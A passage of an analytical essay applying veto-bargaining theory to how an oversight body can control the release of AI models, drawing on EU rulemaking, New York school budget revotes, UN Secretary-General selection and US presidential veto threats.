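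Aghion and Tirole trace rubber-stamping to ordinary features of organizations. A superior may have too many subordinates to supervise, or too little time before a decision is due. Outside members of a thesis jury, for instance, usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once the text is finished. Rubber-stamping is also more likely when several superiors must all agree before they can intervene. But frequent approval can also be deliberate, since a superior may cultivate a reputation for interfering only in important matters, which lets her approve nearly everything and still control what she cares about.

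Aghion and Tirole's superior can choose a different project herself, a right that most oversight bodies lack. A body with only a veto can understand a model perfectly and still face a final offer of 0.6. Its knowledge keeps it from accepting something worse than no release, but doesn't by itself bring the offer down to 0.3. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a body with effective command has real authority over the release level without the formal authority to choose it. They also argue that subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. Likewise, a developer that expects every model to end up at 0.3 has less reason to build one.

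### Command over one feature

A company's safety committee might decide which functions of a model stay switched on and leave the price, launch date and choice of customers to the developer. If the functions always match what the committee wants, and change when it changes its mind, the committee has effective command over the functions but not over the rest of the release. Anyone who claims that a body commands a release therefore has to specify which part.

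The importance of controlling one feature of a decision depends on who cares about that feature. Napel and Widgrén imagine a player with complete control over one feature. If the player cares about nothing else, then from its own point of view it has as much power as anyone could have, but to people who are indifferent to that feature it has no power. A player can also control something that it doesn't care about but that matters greatly to someone else. Their example is the right to pardon a convict one has never heard of.

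A body can also command a feature without achieving its real aim. Suppose it tries to prevent misuse by limiting access to 0.3. The developer complies but monitors the remaining users less closely, and misuse ends up as common as it would have been at 0.6 with proper monitoring.

### When nobody uses the veto

A developer that knows what the oversight body will accept has no reason to submit anything else. The body then approves every model, so its record shows no vetoes. The record would look the same if the body had no information and approved everything, or if it wanted unrestricted release all along. It would also look the same whether the body had to settle for 0.6 or had set the default and got 0.3.

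In the European Union, for example, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, gained rights from 2006 onwards to veto detailed rules drafted by the European Commission. Kaeding and Stack (2016), in *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, found that in ten years the Parliament vetoed 13 measures, less than 0.8 percent of those it received, and the Council vetoed 14, or about 0.2 percent.

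Kaeding and Stack think the new rights were probably useful. Organising a veto takes a lot of work in a large assembly, and the Commission dislikes open conflict, so it is likely to anticipate objections or settle them informally. The US Congress also rarely used a similar veto, which it had for nearly 50 years until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1983. This explanation is plausible, but the counts don't establish it, because a parliament too busy to read the measures would have vetoed just as few. Kaeding and Stack also acknowledge that the negotiations are often private and off the record.

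Agreement without vetoes can have causes other than anticipation. König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, studied 48 Commission proposals on which the member states' positions were known. Governments often voted for changes even when their own position was closer to the existing law, where the simple theory predicts a refusal. This was partly because the Commission favoured proposals on which the governments wanted to move in the same direction. Where they still disagreed about how far to go, König and Junge show that governments could gain by giving way on one proposal in return for support on another in the same field or under negotiation at the same time. An oversight body might likewise accept 0.7 for one model, which is worse for it than no release, in return for a very limited release of the next. Anyone who looked only at the first approval would misjudge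 both what the body wanted and how much power it had.

The number of vetoes is a poor measure of power because it mostly reflects how often the two sides misjudged each other or chose to fight in public. A developer unsure of what the body with the veto will accept may make ambitious offers that are often refused, and a body that can't evaluate models may refuse most of them and gain little. Oregon's voters rejected many school budgets and then approved nearly the same ones. Even the order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in 2026 is evidence of a power to prevent, and doesn't by itself show command over what comes next.

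### Yielding or changing one's mind

Studying the agreements instead of the vetoes is open to an objection from Ganghof. If either side's preferences may change, its acceptance of a proposal can't show whether it lacked the power to get something better or came to think the proposal was best. A developer that switches off a function after the oversight body complains may have given in, or may have been convinced by the complaint that the function was dangerous.

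Ganghof's example is a British government that softened a pension reform when it met strong opposition. One study explained the concessions by treating parts of the government as separate veto players. But the ministers may have come to see more accurately how much the original plan would hurt them, in which case no veto explains the change.

Ganghof makes the same point about the tax cuts that followed the American tax reform of 1986. Two researchers had found that countries with several veto players cut their rates less. His own evidence suggests that finance ministers in many countries, and the vetoers inside each country, changed their minds about what high rates would do to their economies. Australia made large cuts under a Labor government that didn't favour tax reductions for the rich, and its Senate didn't veto them, though it could have.

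This depends on the distinction between what people want to achieve and which policy they think will achieve it. An oversight body's ideal point may move from 0.3 to 0.6 because new tests convince it that the model is safer than it had thought, even though its tolerance for risk hasn't changed. If it then approves a release at 0.6, it gets its ideal point. An observer who still believed that it wanted 0.3 would wrongly conclude that the developer had beaten it.

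Better evidence starts with a record of what each side wanted before bargaining began. König and Junge used data from interviews in which experts identified the position each government initially favoured on 174 disputed issues in 66 proposals. For AI releases, the body could write down its preferred terms before it sees the developer's proposal, and investigators could compare those terms with the developer's earlier launch plans. Such statements are useful only if the people making them have no reason to distort them. A body that wants 0.3 and faces a final offer would gain by claiming to want 0.15, since the developer would then offer 0.3. Keeping the statements sealed until after the decision would be safer.

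A change in the body's membership allows a more direct test. Suppose a new government appoints a more cautious head, for reasons unrelated to any model, and the body's ideal point falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Under command, the next comparable release also falls from 0.3 to 0.2. With a bare veto and a default of 0, it falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If the body refuses small gains, with Ganghof's ratio at 0.6, it falls from 0.48 to 0.32. If the body was just lucky or was approving everything blindly, the release doesn't move. The case for command is stronger the closer the release is to the body's ideal point and the more closely its change matches the change in that point. Models differ and appointments are rare, so a single change would be suggestive at best.

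Researchers can also use changes in the right to veto. The European Parliament and the Council had no veto over these Commission rules before 2006, so researchers could compare the content of similar rules from before and after that date. To find out whether a developer yielded or changed its mind, they could look at places where the oversight body has no authority, or wait until its authority ends. If the developer then switches the function back on, it very probably yielded. If it leaves the function off, it may have changed its mind, or may only want to avoid maintaining two versions.

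## What repeated rejection adds

An oversight body that can refuse as often as it likes could try to turn its veto into command by rejecting 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.4, and accepting when the developer offers 0.3. This works only if the developer expects the refusals to continue. Whether the developer should expect that depends mostly on what it knows about the body and on whether it can repeat its last offer.

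### Why a threat to keep refusing can fail

Suppose the developer knows that the body wants 0.3, only the developer may make offers, and there is no release until the two agree. Primo (2002), in *Rethinking Political Bargaining*, analysed this kind of bargaining, in which one proposer can make any number of offers. He found the same outcome as in Romer and Rosenthal's single-offer model, regardless of the number of rounds or the parties' patience. On the release scale, the developer still gets 0.6.

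The reason is that refusing an offer is worth only what the body will get later. The body's gain from a release is how much closer the release is to 0.3 than no release is. A release at 0.3 gives a gain of 0.3, and one at 0.6 gives none. Suppose each round of delay reduces the body's gain by 10 percent, and the body hopes for a release at 0.3 in the next round. Waiting is then worth a gain of 0.27, so the body would accept a release at 0.33 now, and the developer has no reason to offer anything lower. But this means that 0.33 is also the best the body can hope for in the next round. Waiting for that is worth 0.243, so the body would accept 0.357 now. Repeating the argument raises the offer to 0.38, then 0.40, and eventually to 0.6.

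To prove this in general, let *G* be the largest gain the body could ever get from an offer, and let one round of delay multiply the value of a gain by *δ* < 1. The body accepts any offer today that gives it more than *δG*, so the developer never offers it more than that. *G* therefore can't be larger than *δG*, which is possible only if *G* is zero. The result is the same whether a round of delay reduces the value of a gain by 1 percent or 10 percent.

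The proof requires offers that the developer can adjust by tiny amounts. Real releases may change in larger steps, because a developer adds whole groups of customers or switches on whole functions. If the steps are 0.1 wide, a body that expects 0.3 in the next round values waiting at 0.27, while accepting 0.4 now would give it a gain of only 0.2. It therefore refuses 0.4, and the developer, anticipating this, offers 0.3. But expecting 0.6 is just as stable, because a body that expects 0.6 in the next round gains nothing by waiting and accepts 0.6 now. Unlimited rejection therefore makes command possible here but doesn't guarantee it. If everybody knows which round is the last, command is impossible, because the body will accept 0.6 in that round and so, by backward induction, in every earlier one.

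The proof also assumes that delay makes the body worse off. If the body doesn't care whether a release comes this month or next year, *δ* is 1, and *G* can be anything up to 0.3. Refusing 0.33 then makes sense if the body expects 0.3 later. Officials may not mind delay even when the public does, because the people who lose by waiting are those who would have used the model.

### When the developer doesn't know what the body wants

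A developer usually has to guess the body's ideal point, so it learns something from each refusal. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) models a proposer who can make offers indefinitely to a vetoer whose ideal point only the vetoer knows.

Bargaining with repeated rejection can resemble a problem that the economist Ronald Coase described in 1972. A monopolist would like to charge a high price first and cut it later for customers who won't pay that much. Patient customers see the cut coming and wait, so the monopolist ends up charging everybody the low price. Economists call this Coasian dynamics.

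In the case of releases, the developer might start at 0.9. If the body refuses, the developer concludes that the body probably wants less and tries 0.8, then 0.7. A body that wants 0.3 and loses little by waiting refuses until the offers get close to 0.3, then accepts, because lower offers would be worse for it. Ali and colleagues prove that this can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. When both sides are patient, the developer lowers its offers so quickly that the body gets approximately its ideal point with almost no delay. A body that wanted 0.2 would hold out slightly longer and get 0.2. The body therefore has effective command without proposing anything or controlling the default.

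Repeated rejection only works fully if the developer thinks the body might want no release at all. If the developer knows that the body's ideal point is between 0.2 and 0.5, it never offers less than 0.4, because even the most cautious possible body would accept 0.4. A body at 0.3 therefore gets 0.4. If the developer is certain that the body wants 0.3, it never offers less than 0.6. The body's power therefore comes from the developer's belief that it might be more cautious than it is.

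The developer has a better strategy than starting high and coming down. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the body is cautious and wants 0.3, and a 70 percent chance that the body is relaxed and wants 0.55. If the developer knew which, it could get 0.6 from a cautious body and 1 from a relaxed one. But a relaxed body much prefers 0.6 to 1, so it refuses 1 if it expects the developer to offer 0.6 next. The developer then gets 0.6 from either body.

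Instead, the developer can begin with an offer just under 0.1. The cautious body accepts because it prefers this to no release and expects the developer to insist on 1 after a refusal. The relaxed body refuses because 1 is slightly closer to its ideal point than the first offer. After the refusal, the developer knows that it faces the relaxed body and offers 1. It can credibly stick to that offer because it has ruled out the cautious body, which a lower offer might have won over. The relaxed body then accepts 1 rather than go without a release. Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging.

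| Developer's strategy | Release if the body wants 0.3 | Release if it wants 0.55 | Average release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final offer of 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Offers that start high and fall | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Leapfrogging | about 0.1 | 1 | about 0.73 |

The chance to make more offers can therefore hurt or help the developer. Ali and colleagues' main result is that, under certain conditions, a patient proposer can do almost as well as if it could commit in advance to a whole sequence of offers. If the body's ideal point can lie anywhere in a range, the developer can begin by offering 0, which amounts to a promise to shelve the model. Only a very cautious body accepts. After a refusal, the developer starts high and lowers its offers to a floor. It can stop there because the most cautious bodies have already accepted 0. With a floor of 0.4, for example, a body whose ideal point is 0.3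 gets 0.4.

In many situations, both falling offers and leapfrogging can be equilibria, and Ali and colleagues suggest that which one occurs depends on norms. A longer horizon makes leapfrogging more feasible. In Evdokimov's (2022) model, which has only two rounds and a proposer who always wants more, the only equilibrium has falling offers when a single vetoer decides.

Leapfrogging in AI releases faces a more serious obstacle. Ali and colleagues assume that bargaining ends with the first accepted offer, but a developer whose model is on sale at 0.1 can ask for more a month later. Suppose the relaxed body accepts 0.1 and so is mistaken for the cautious one. With 0.1 as the new default, a cautious body would accept up to 0.5, so the developer offers 0.5 next, which is only 0.05 away from what the relaxed body wants. The relaxed body therefore has a strong reason to accept 0.1, and the developer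 can no longer tell the two bodies apart. Falling offers don't have this weakness, since a body that has got its ideal point can veto any later change. They are probably the better guide to products that developers update every few weeks.

The results also apply to a committee that decides by simple majority, as long as the developer learns only whether its offer passed. A committee that publishes how its members voted gives away information that it could have used.

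New York law, as published by the State Senate, lets a school district put a rejected budget, unchanged or revised, to a second vote but not a third. After a second defeat, the district must adopt a contingency budget that raises no more in property tax than the year before. Closure, which Oregon's superintendents used as a threat, is not the default in New York.

Voters rarely reject school budgets. In May, 645 budgets passed and 29 failed, according to *95.7 Percent Passage Rate for School Budgets 2026* (NYSUT, 2026), a fact sheet from the state's teachers' union. *New Yorkers back public schools in state's budget revotes* (Belmont, 2026), also from the union, reported that voters then approved 82 percent of the budgets in the June revotes and rejected five.

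The choice between conceding and insisting is easiest to see in districts that wanted to raise taxes by more than the state cap allows, since exceeding the cap requires 60 percent of the votes. After a defeat, such a district can cut its plan to fit under the cap or try again to exceed it. The table combines two lists from the New York State School Boards Association (NYSSBA), *2023 Budget Re-Votes* (2023) and *2024 Budget Re-Votes* (2024), with the 2025 results from Heiser's *21 of 24 school budgets pass on revote* (2025).

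| Year | Second votes that passed | Passed after retreating below the cap | Passed after exceeding the cap again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 2024 | 17 of 18 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 |
| 2025 | 21 of 24 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 6 |

All 23 districts that lowered their proposed budgets below the cap won approval. Their new budgets could pass without being much better for voters, because a budget below the cap needs only a simple majority. Of the 14 above-cap budgets that failed in May 2026, six had won more than half of the votes.

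Odessa-Montour is a cleaner example because it needed 60 percent both times. Its first budget got 57 percent. According to Finger Lakes Daily News' *Revised School Budgets Pass in Prattsburgh, Odessa-Montour*, the district then cut the planned tax increase from nearly 13 percent to 6.2 percent, and voters approved it by 279 to 91. The margin suggests a smaller concession might have been enough. Germantown, by contrast, lost its first vote in 2025 by seven votes, resubmitted the same budget and passed it with 60.4 percent.

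Most of this looks like a proposer lowering its offers after misjudging what voters will accept. It doesn't show that voters got the budget they wanted.

### A reputation built over many models

A body that reviews one model after another has a further reason to refuse. If it turns down 0.5, it gives up a gain of 0.1 now, but it gains 0.3 later if the next developer offers 0.3 instead of 0.6. That later gain depends on whether the refusal changes what the next developer expects.

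David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) analyzes a chain store that fights new competitors to scare off others. The same reasoning applies to oversight if each model comes from a different developer, every developer can see the body's record, and the body has some chance *q* of being rigid, meaning it will never accept more than 0.3. Otherwise it is flexible and would accept 0.6 if no other models were coming.

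With one model left, an offer of 0.6 succeeds only with a flexible body, so the average release is 0.6 × (1 − *q*). An offer of 0.3 always succeeds. The developer therefore offers 0.3 if *q* is above 1/2.

With two models left, a flexible body can profit from imitating a rigid one. If *q* is below 1/2, the flexible body refuses 0.6 just often enough that the next developer, after seeing a refusal, puts the chance of a rigid body at exactly 1/2. That estimate is correct only if the overall chance of a refusal is 2*q*. The first developer anticipates this, so it prefers to offer 0.3 if 0.6 × (1 − 2*q*) is less than 0.3, which is true when *q* is above 1/4. Each additional model halves this threshold, so with seven models to come it is below 1 percent.

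The early developers would all offer 0.3 from the start, so none would be vetoed. The reputation weakens when the body has little left to protect, for example when its mandate is about to expire. It is also slow to change. If a body known for insisting on 0.3 comes to want 0.2, it may have to refuse several models before developers believe it, and it lacks full command until they do. Announcing a standard might shorten this period.

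The assumption of a different developer each time is also doubtful for AI, where a few large companies build the most advanced models. A company that expects to submit ten more models has its own reputation to consider, and might accept a refusal of the first to convince the body that it will never go below 0.6. The simple calculation no longer applies when both sides are weighing the effect on later submissions, and a regulator facing one dominant developer can't count on winning.

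### What delay is worth

In Primo's setting, even a developer that loses money with each week of delay doesn't give way first, because the body never gets to make an offer. Delay starts to matter once the body sometimes gets to make one.

The political scientist Nolan McCarty built a model in which members of an assembly divide a dollar. In each round, every member has some probability of being the proposer, and members also differ in their veto rights. According to adambrown.info's *McCarty*, a set of notes on his article, the model implies that constitutional designers could produce "almost any expected political outcome" by adjusting veto rights, proposal rights or both.

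A version with two parties shows how the two rights interact. The developer and the oversight body must agree on how to divide the dollar, and the body makes the offer in each round with probability *p*. A round of delay costs the developer a fraction *d* of whatever it will get and costs the body a fraction *b*. Whoever makes the offer gives the other side just what waiting is worth to it. If *V* is the body's expected share, then

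*V* = *p* × [1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *V*)] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*V*,

which gives

*V* = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

If delay costs both sides the same, the body's share is its probability of proposing, *p*. If the body proposes one time in ten, but delay costs the developer 9 percent a round and the body 1 percent, the body expects half of the dollar. The developer's impatience increases the body's share only if the body has some chance of proposing. If *p* is zero, the body gets nothing, however much delay costs the developer.

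Adding a third party makes the contrast more extreme. Suppose three members divide a dollar by majority vote, one has a veto, each proposes a third of the time, and each round of delay reduces the value of everyone's share by 5 percent. The member with the veto can expect 84 cents and the others 8 cents each, because it needs only one of their votes and can play them off against each other. If the veto holder could never propose, it would get nothing, and the other two would expect 50 cents each.

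A body that can formally only refuse may still have some power to propose in practice. If the developer treats the body's suggestions in a meeting as offers it can accept, *p* is above zero, and the developer's losses from delay start to affect the outcome.

### A developer that runs out of options

So far, the developer could always repeat a rejected offer, but some procedures don't allow this. Suppose there are five possible sets of terms for a release, at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The developer prefers higher values and the oversight body prefers lower ones. They must adopt one of the five, and an option that the body has rejected can't be proposed again. If the body may reject *r* options, the developer gets its (*r* + 1)th choice. With one rejection, the release is at 0.7. With four, it is at 0.3, the body's favourite.

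The proof works backwards from the case with no rejections left, in which the developer takes its favourite remaining option. The next step is to show that if the rule holds with *r* − 1 rejections left, it also holds with *r* left.

- If the developer offers one of its top *r* choices, the body rejects it. The offer is then dead and *r* − 1 rejections are left, so by the rule the developer gets its *r*th choice among the remaining options. This was originally its (*r* + 1)th choice, which the body prefers to the offer.
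- If the developer offers its (*r* + 1)th choice, the body accepts it. Rejecting it would lead to the developer's *r*th choice, which the body likes less.
- If the developer offers anything lower on its list, the body accepts that too, and the developer does worse than it had to.

The developer therefore can't do better than its (*r* + 1)th choice, which it can get by offering it immediately. The rule holds for no rejections, so it also holds for one to four.

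With four rejections, the body can strike out any four of the five options. If its preference changed to 0.4, it would get 0.4. It has effective command over the choice, and it doesn't need to bluff, because every rejection leads to an outcome it likes better.

The result changes if the body can refuse once more after using up its rejections, and the developer then releases nothing. The body prefers 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to no release, but prefers no release to 0.7 or 1.

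| Rejections allowed | One option must be adopted | One further refusal means no release | Same, but the developer won't release below 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The possibility of no release protects a body that has few rejections, since nobody can force it to accept 0.7 or 1. Its first two rejections then add nothing, because the developer can use them up by offering 1 and 0.7, which the body would have refused anyway. Only the third and fourth rejections lower the release.

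In the last column, a release below 0.45 wouldn't cover the developer's costs. If the body rejects 0.5, no option is left that both sides prefer to no release. The body knows this, so it accepts 0.5 no matter how many rejections it is allowed. A developer that would rather walk away than release at a loss therefore limits what even an unlimited veto can achieve.

The number of options matters as much as the number of rejections. Suppose one option must be adopted and the developer can vary its terms in steps of 0.01. There are then 71 options between 0.3 and 1, and four rejections bring the release down only to 0.96. A developer that can resubmit almost the same model with a slightly different filter will never run out of options. The body's rejections have force only if the rules, or the nature of the choice, make each new proposal substantially different from the last.

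### When each decision becomes the next default

In some institutions, each decision stands until somebody changes it. Salvatore Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* (2021) models a committee that divides a fixed sum in every period and keeps the previous division unless it passes a new one. One member has a veto, and any member may get the chance to propose. Nunnari proves that the veto holder eventually gets almost everything, whatever the first division was.

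Suppose three members share 100 and vote short-sightedly. The member with the veto has 20, the other two have 40 each, and a proposal passes if a majority including the veto holder supports it. The veto holder first proposes 60 for itself, 40 for the second member and nothing for the third. The second member loses nothing and votes yes. Later, the veto holder proposes to take all 100. The third member, who now has nothing to lose, votes yes. Nobody can reverse this without the veto holder's consent.

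Nunnari finds that patience slows the process, because far-sighted members see the danger and resist. The process is also slower when the veto holder proposes less often. His laboratory experiments supported the theory's main predictions.

This is much more power than a veto gives over a single decision, but it depends on having a turn to propose. In the example, if only the other two could propose, each would take the other's 40 when proposing and leave the veto holder at 20. The power also depends on there being a third party whose share the others can take. A regulator facing one developer has no such third party, but one with a veto on a council of competing developers would.

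*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, by Ali and colleagues, also uses a moving default, but the same agenda setter makes every proposal. In their example, the setter likes *w* best, followed by *x*, *y* and *z*, and the initial default is *z*. Three voters with the following rankings decide by majority.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| First | *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* |
| Second | *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* |
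| Third | *y*, *z*, *w*, *x* |

With three rounds, the setter proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and every proposal passes. All three voters end up with *w*, although each prefers the original default. The first proposal passes because the voters know that rejecting *y* would lead to *x* in the end, and two of the three prefer *w* to *x*.

The setter is no longer a dictator if one voter's consent is always necessary. If the second voter has a veto, the process stops at *x*, because she blocks the step to *w*. If the third voter has the veto, it stops at *y*, and if the first has it, the default never moves from *z*. In each case, the setter can move the default towards her own goal only until it reaches the vetoer's favourite option, because the vetoer blocks any further change.

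This depends on the other voters, because the setter also needs their votes and they won't let her skip the vetoer's ideal point. A developer facing a single oversight body on the release scale has no such constraint. It can go from 0 to 0.6 in one step, past the body's ideal point, and the body's veto then only prevents it from going further.

Ali and colleagues also found that the setter does best with a moderate number of rounds and a fixed end. Earlier research on talks without a deadline had concluded that the setter is considerably weaker when decisions can always be reopened. A setter may therefore benefit from a deadline even though it limits the number of offers.

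### Choosing a UN Secretary-General

The United Nations chooses its Secretary-General by a procedure that sets no limit on rejections. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), a candidate needs nine votes in the 15-member Council and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Candidates are distinct alternatives that can't be adjusted slightly, so the choice resembles the five-option example more than most decisions do. But a rejected candidate can stay in the race, and five countries can veto, rather than one.

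In 1981, China vetoed Kurt Waldheim of Austria 16 times when he sought a third term as Secretary-General. China supported Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania, whom the United States blocked just as persistently. Africanews' *All seven candidates to lead UN receive Security Council veto* (2026) traces the Council's informal straw polls to an attempt to break this deadlock. Both men withdrew, and on 11 December the Council recommended Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru. The result was a compromise for both vetoing states. China got a Secretary-General from the developing world, as it had wanted, but not the man it had supported.

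In 1996, the United States cast the only vote against a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt, whom the other 14 members supported. In the straw polls that followed, France opposed Kofi Annan of Ghana, whom Washington favoured, but it eventually gave way, and the Council recommended Annan on 13 December. France had the same formal right to keep refusing, so that right alone can't explain why the United States got the candidate it wanted. Annan also needed a government to support him and at least nine votes, and an American veto could not provide either.

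The 2026 contest began on 30 July. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the first straw poll with 10 "encourage" votes, according to The National's *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll* (2026). In the sixth poll, on 16 October, the permanent members used red ballots for the first time to show whether a candidate faced a veto, and all seven candidates did. KSAT's *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026) reported that two permanent members opposed each of the three leading candidates, and that the American and Russian ambassadors did not rule out new candidates.

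New candidates followed, including the diplomat Lana Nusseibeh, whom the United Arab Emirates nominated on 21 October, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. After the ninth poll, on 20 November, Massoud (2026) reported in *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution in race* that the American ambassador had told candidates without enough support to "step aside". In the tenth, on 30 November, every candidate still faced at least one potential veto. Grynspan had 11 votes in favour but still had two permanent members against her. Nusseibeh had eight in favour, and the number of permanent members against her had fallen from three to one.

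Repeated rejection had therefore changed the list of candidates but produced no winner by early December. The ballots are secret, so we can't know whether any vetoer was close to getting its favourite. The permanent members have some influence over the agenda beyond their vetoes, because they can encourage friendly governments to nominate someone.

It is also unclear what will happen if no successor has been chosen when Guterres's term ends on 31 December. WPXI's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* reported speculation among diplomats that a current under-secretary-general could serve as a caretaker. A permanent member can keep refusing if it would be content with a caretaker, but has a reason to give way if it dreads a vacancy.

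A veto may achieve little when others control the default. In 1950, the Soviet Union vetoed the Security Council's recommendation of a second term for Trygve Lie of Norway, the first Secretary-General. The General Assembly then voted to extend his term by three years without a Council recommendation.

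## Approval with conditions and published standards

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto one candidate for Secretary-General after another without naming anyone it would accept. An oversight body could instead announce its acceptance set, the options it will approve, before the developer proposes anything. If the developer believes the announcement, the body can get the offer it wants without rejecting anything.

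### Announcing the limit first

*Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (Miller 2017) adds an opening stage to the setter model. The president first divides all possible bills into those he will sign and those he will veto, and he can't change the division later. The legislature then either passes a bill he has called acceptable or ends up with the default.

The oversight body announces that it will approve nothing above 0.3 on the release scale. The developer wants 1, but it can now get only a release of up to 0.3 or none at all, so it proposes 0.3. If the body came to want 0.2, it would announce 0.2 and the developer would propose that. The body has effective command, even though the developer writes every proposal and the body never refuses one. As Miller puts it, the vetoer has seized the first-mover advantage that otherwise belongs to the proposer.

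A credible announcement can push a proposer past its own ideal point, which a bare veto never does. Suppose a developer wants to keep a medical model at 0.4, while a health ministry with a veto wants 0.6 so that more hospitals can use it. With a bare veto, the developer proposes 0.4 and the ministry accepts. If the ministry can commit to refusing anything below 0.6, the developer proposes 0.6, which it still prefers to no release. In Miller's example, a free-spending president makes a legislature spend more than it would like.

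The announcement can't leave the developer with less than it gets under the default, or make it release at a loss. If the developer can't cover its costs below 0.45, a limit of 0.45 is better for the body than one of 0.3.

The body may not know those costs. Suppose it sees a 60 percent chance that the developer will release at a limit of 0.3 and a 40 percent chance that the developer will release only at 0.45. Compared with no release, the body gains 0.3 from a release at 0.3 and 0.15 from a release at 0.45. A limit of 0.3 therefore gives it an average gain of 0.18, while a limit of 0.45 gives it a certain 0.15. The body chooses 0.3 and accepts a 40 percent chance of no release. It now in effect makes the final offer, so it also bears the risk of misjudging what the developer will accept.

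### What makes the limit believable

If the body says it will refuse 0.7, the developer has good reason to believe it, because 0.7 is worse for the body than no release. Miller calls this a warning. Saying it will refuse 0.5 is a threat, because the body would rather approve 0.5 once it is proposed.

Ingberman and Yao (1991), in *Circumventing Formal Structure through Commitment*, argue that a president who can make "clear-cut" commitments can overcome Congress's control of the agenda. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, explain that the president commits by naming the bills he will accept, and incurs a fixed penalty if he signs any other.

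With no release as the default, the oversight body gains 0.6 − *x* from approving a release at *x*, for any *x* above 0.3. It will break its rule only if this gain is larger than the penalty, *k*, so the lowest limit it can hold is 0.6 − *k*. A penalty of 0.1 supports a limit of 0.5. A limit of 0.3, the body's preferred level, requires a penalty at least as large as the body's gain from a release at that level, which is also 0.3.

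A penalty that grows with the size of the violation works less well than a fixed one. Suppose the body announces a limit of 0.3 and loses 0.01 for every 0.01 it goes over. At 0.45, it gains 0.15 from the release and loses 0.15 for breaking its word, so it will accept anything up to 0.45, and the developer will ask for 0.45. Cameron and colleagues likewise find that a president facing no risk of an override does better with the fixed penalty. A published numerical threshold is therefore more useful to the body than a promise to be careful, because nobody can say at what point the body has broken such a promise.

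The penalty must have a source, which could be a law that forbids approvals above 0.3 and lets a court annul them. If a body that reviews many models backs down, it may also lose its reputation for firmness. Or an outside audience, such as voters or a legislature that controls the body's budget, may punish it for backing down.

The legal route complicates effective command. If a legislature writes 0.3 into a statute, the developer will believe the limit, but the release will follow the legislature's wishes rather than the body's. If the body can rewrite the rule whenever it likes, it can follow its own wishes but can also relax the rule as soon as a developer submits 0.5. A sensible compromise is to let the body change its standard for future applications but not for one it has already received, because that is when it is most tempted to relax the standard.

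### Threats that are only words

Many threats carry no penalty for the person making them, and economists call such statements cheap talk. In *Veto Threats*, Matthews (1989) asks whether they can still matter when the proposer doesn't know what the vetoer wants. In his model, the vetoer speaks first, then the proposer makes one offer.

Suppose a developer wants the highest average release and thinks the oversight body could have any of four ideal points. The default is 0. Without any talk, the developer would offer 1. The body would accept if it had either of the two most permissive ideal points, so the average release would be 0.6. If the body can speak first, the following can happen.

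| Body's ideal point | Chance | What the body says | Developer's offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | objects | 0.6 | refusal, no release |
| 0.3 | 30% | objects | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.55 | 20% | objects | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 40% | agrees | 1 | 1 |

The body at 0.9 has no reason to object, because it prefers 1 to 0.6. An objection therefore tells the developer that it isn't facing the body at 0.9, and 0.6 becomes its best offer. The average release rises to 0.7, so the developer gains from listening. The body at 0.55 is bluffing when it objects, because it would have accepted 1 but prefers 0.6. Matthews notes that bodies veto only the compromise offer.

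The body can't use talk to reveal exactly what it wants. Suppose the developer believed any body that claimed to want 0.1, and offered it 0.2. The body at 0.3 would make the same claim, because it prefers 0.2 to 0.6. Three out of four such claims would then come from the body at 0.3, so the developer would go back to offering 0.6. In *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, Cameron and McCarty (2004) describe the general result that even the most informative speech only separates an accommodating vetoer from all the others. The developer may also ignore everything the body says. If the developer already knows that the body wants 0.3, talk changes nothing and the offer is 0.6.

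Cheap talk can therefore win a compromise, but it cannot give the veto holder command. Cameron and colleagues tested the cheap-talk theory against the theory of binding commitments, using 443 bills that Congress sent to American presidents between 1945 and 1992. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of them.

| What Congress changed after the threat | Bills | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 0 | 33 |
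| Some of what the president objected to | 63 | 27 | 36 |
| Everything he objected to | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Presidents vetoed every threatened bill that Congress left unchanged, so the threats were not empty. But they often signed bills that met only some of their objections, which a president bound by a firm commitment would never do. The sample includes every veto of a significant bill but only some of the signed bills. Correcting for this, Cameron and colleagues estimate that presidents signed 53 percent of threatened bills after partial concessions. They conclude that cheap talk explains the data better than commitment does.

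On this evidence, a body that announces 0.3 with nothing to hold it to that number should expect an outcome between 0.3 and 0.6. However, the study measures concessions against what presidents said they wanted, and a president who expects to get half may ask for twice as much. It also leaves out bills that died in Congress after a threat. Presidents have continued to threaten vetoes. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* counts 844 threatened authorization bills from 1985 to 2016, a period when actual vetoes became much rarer.

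### When the developer writes the menu

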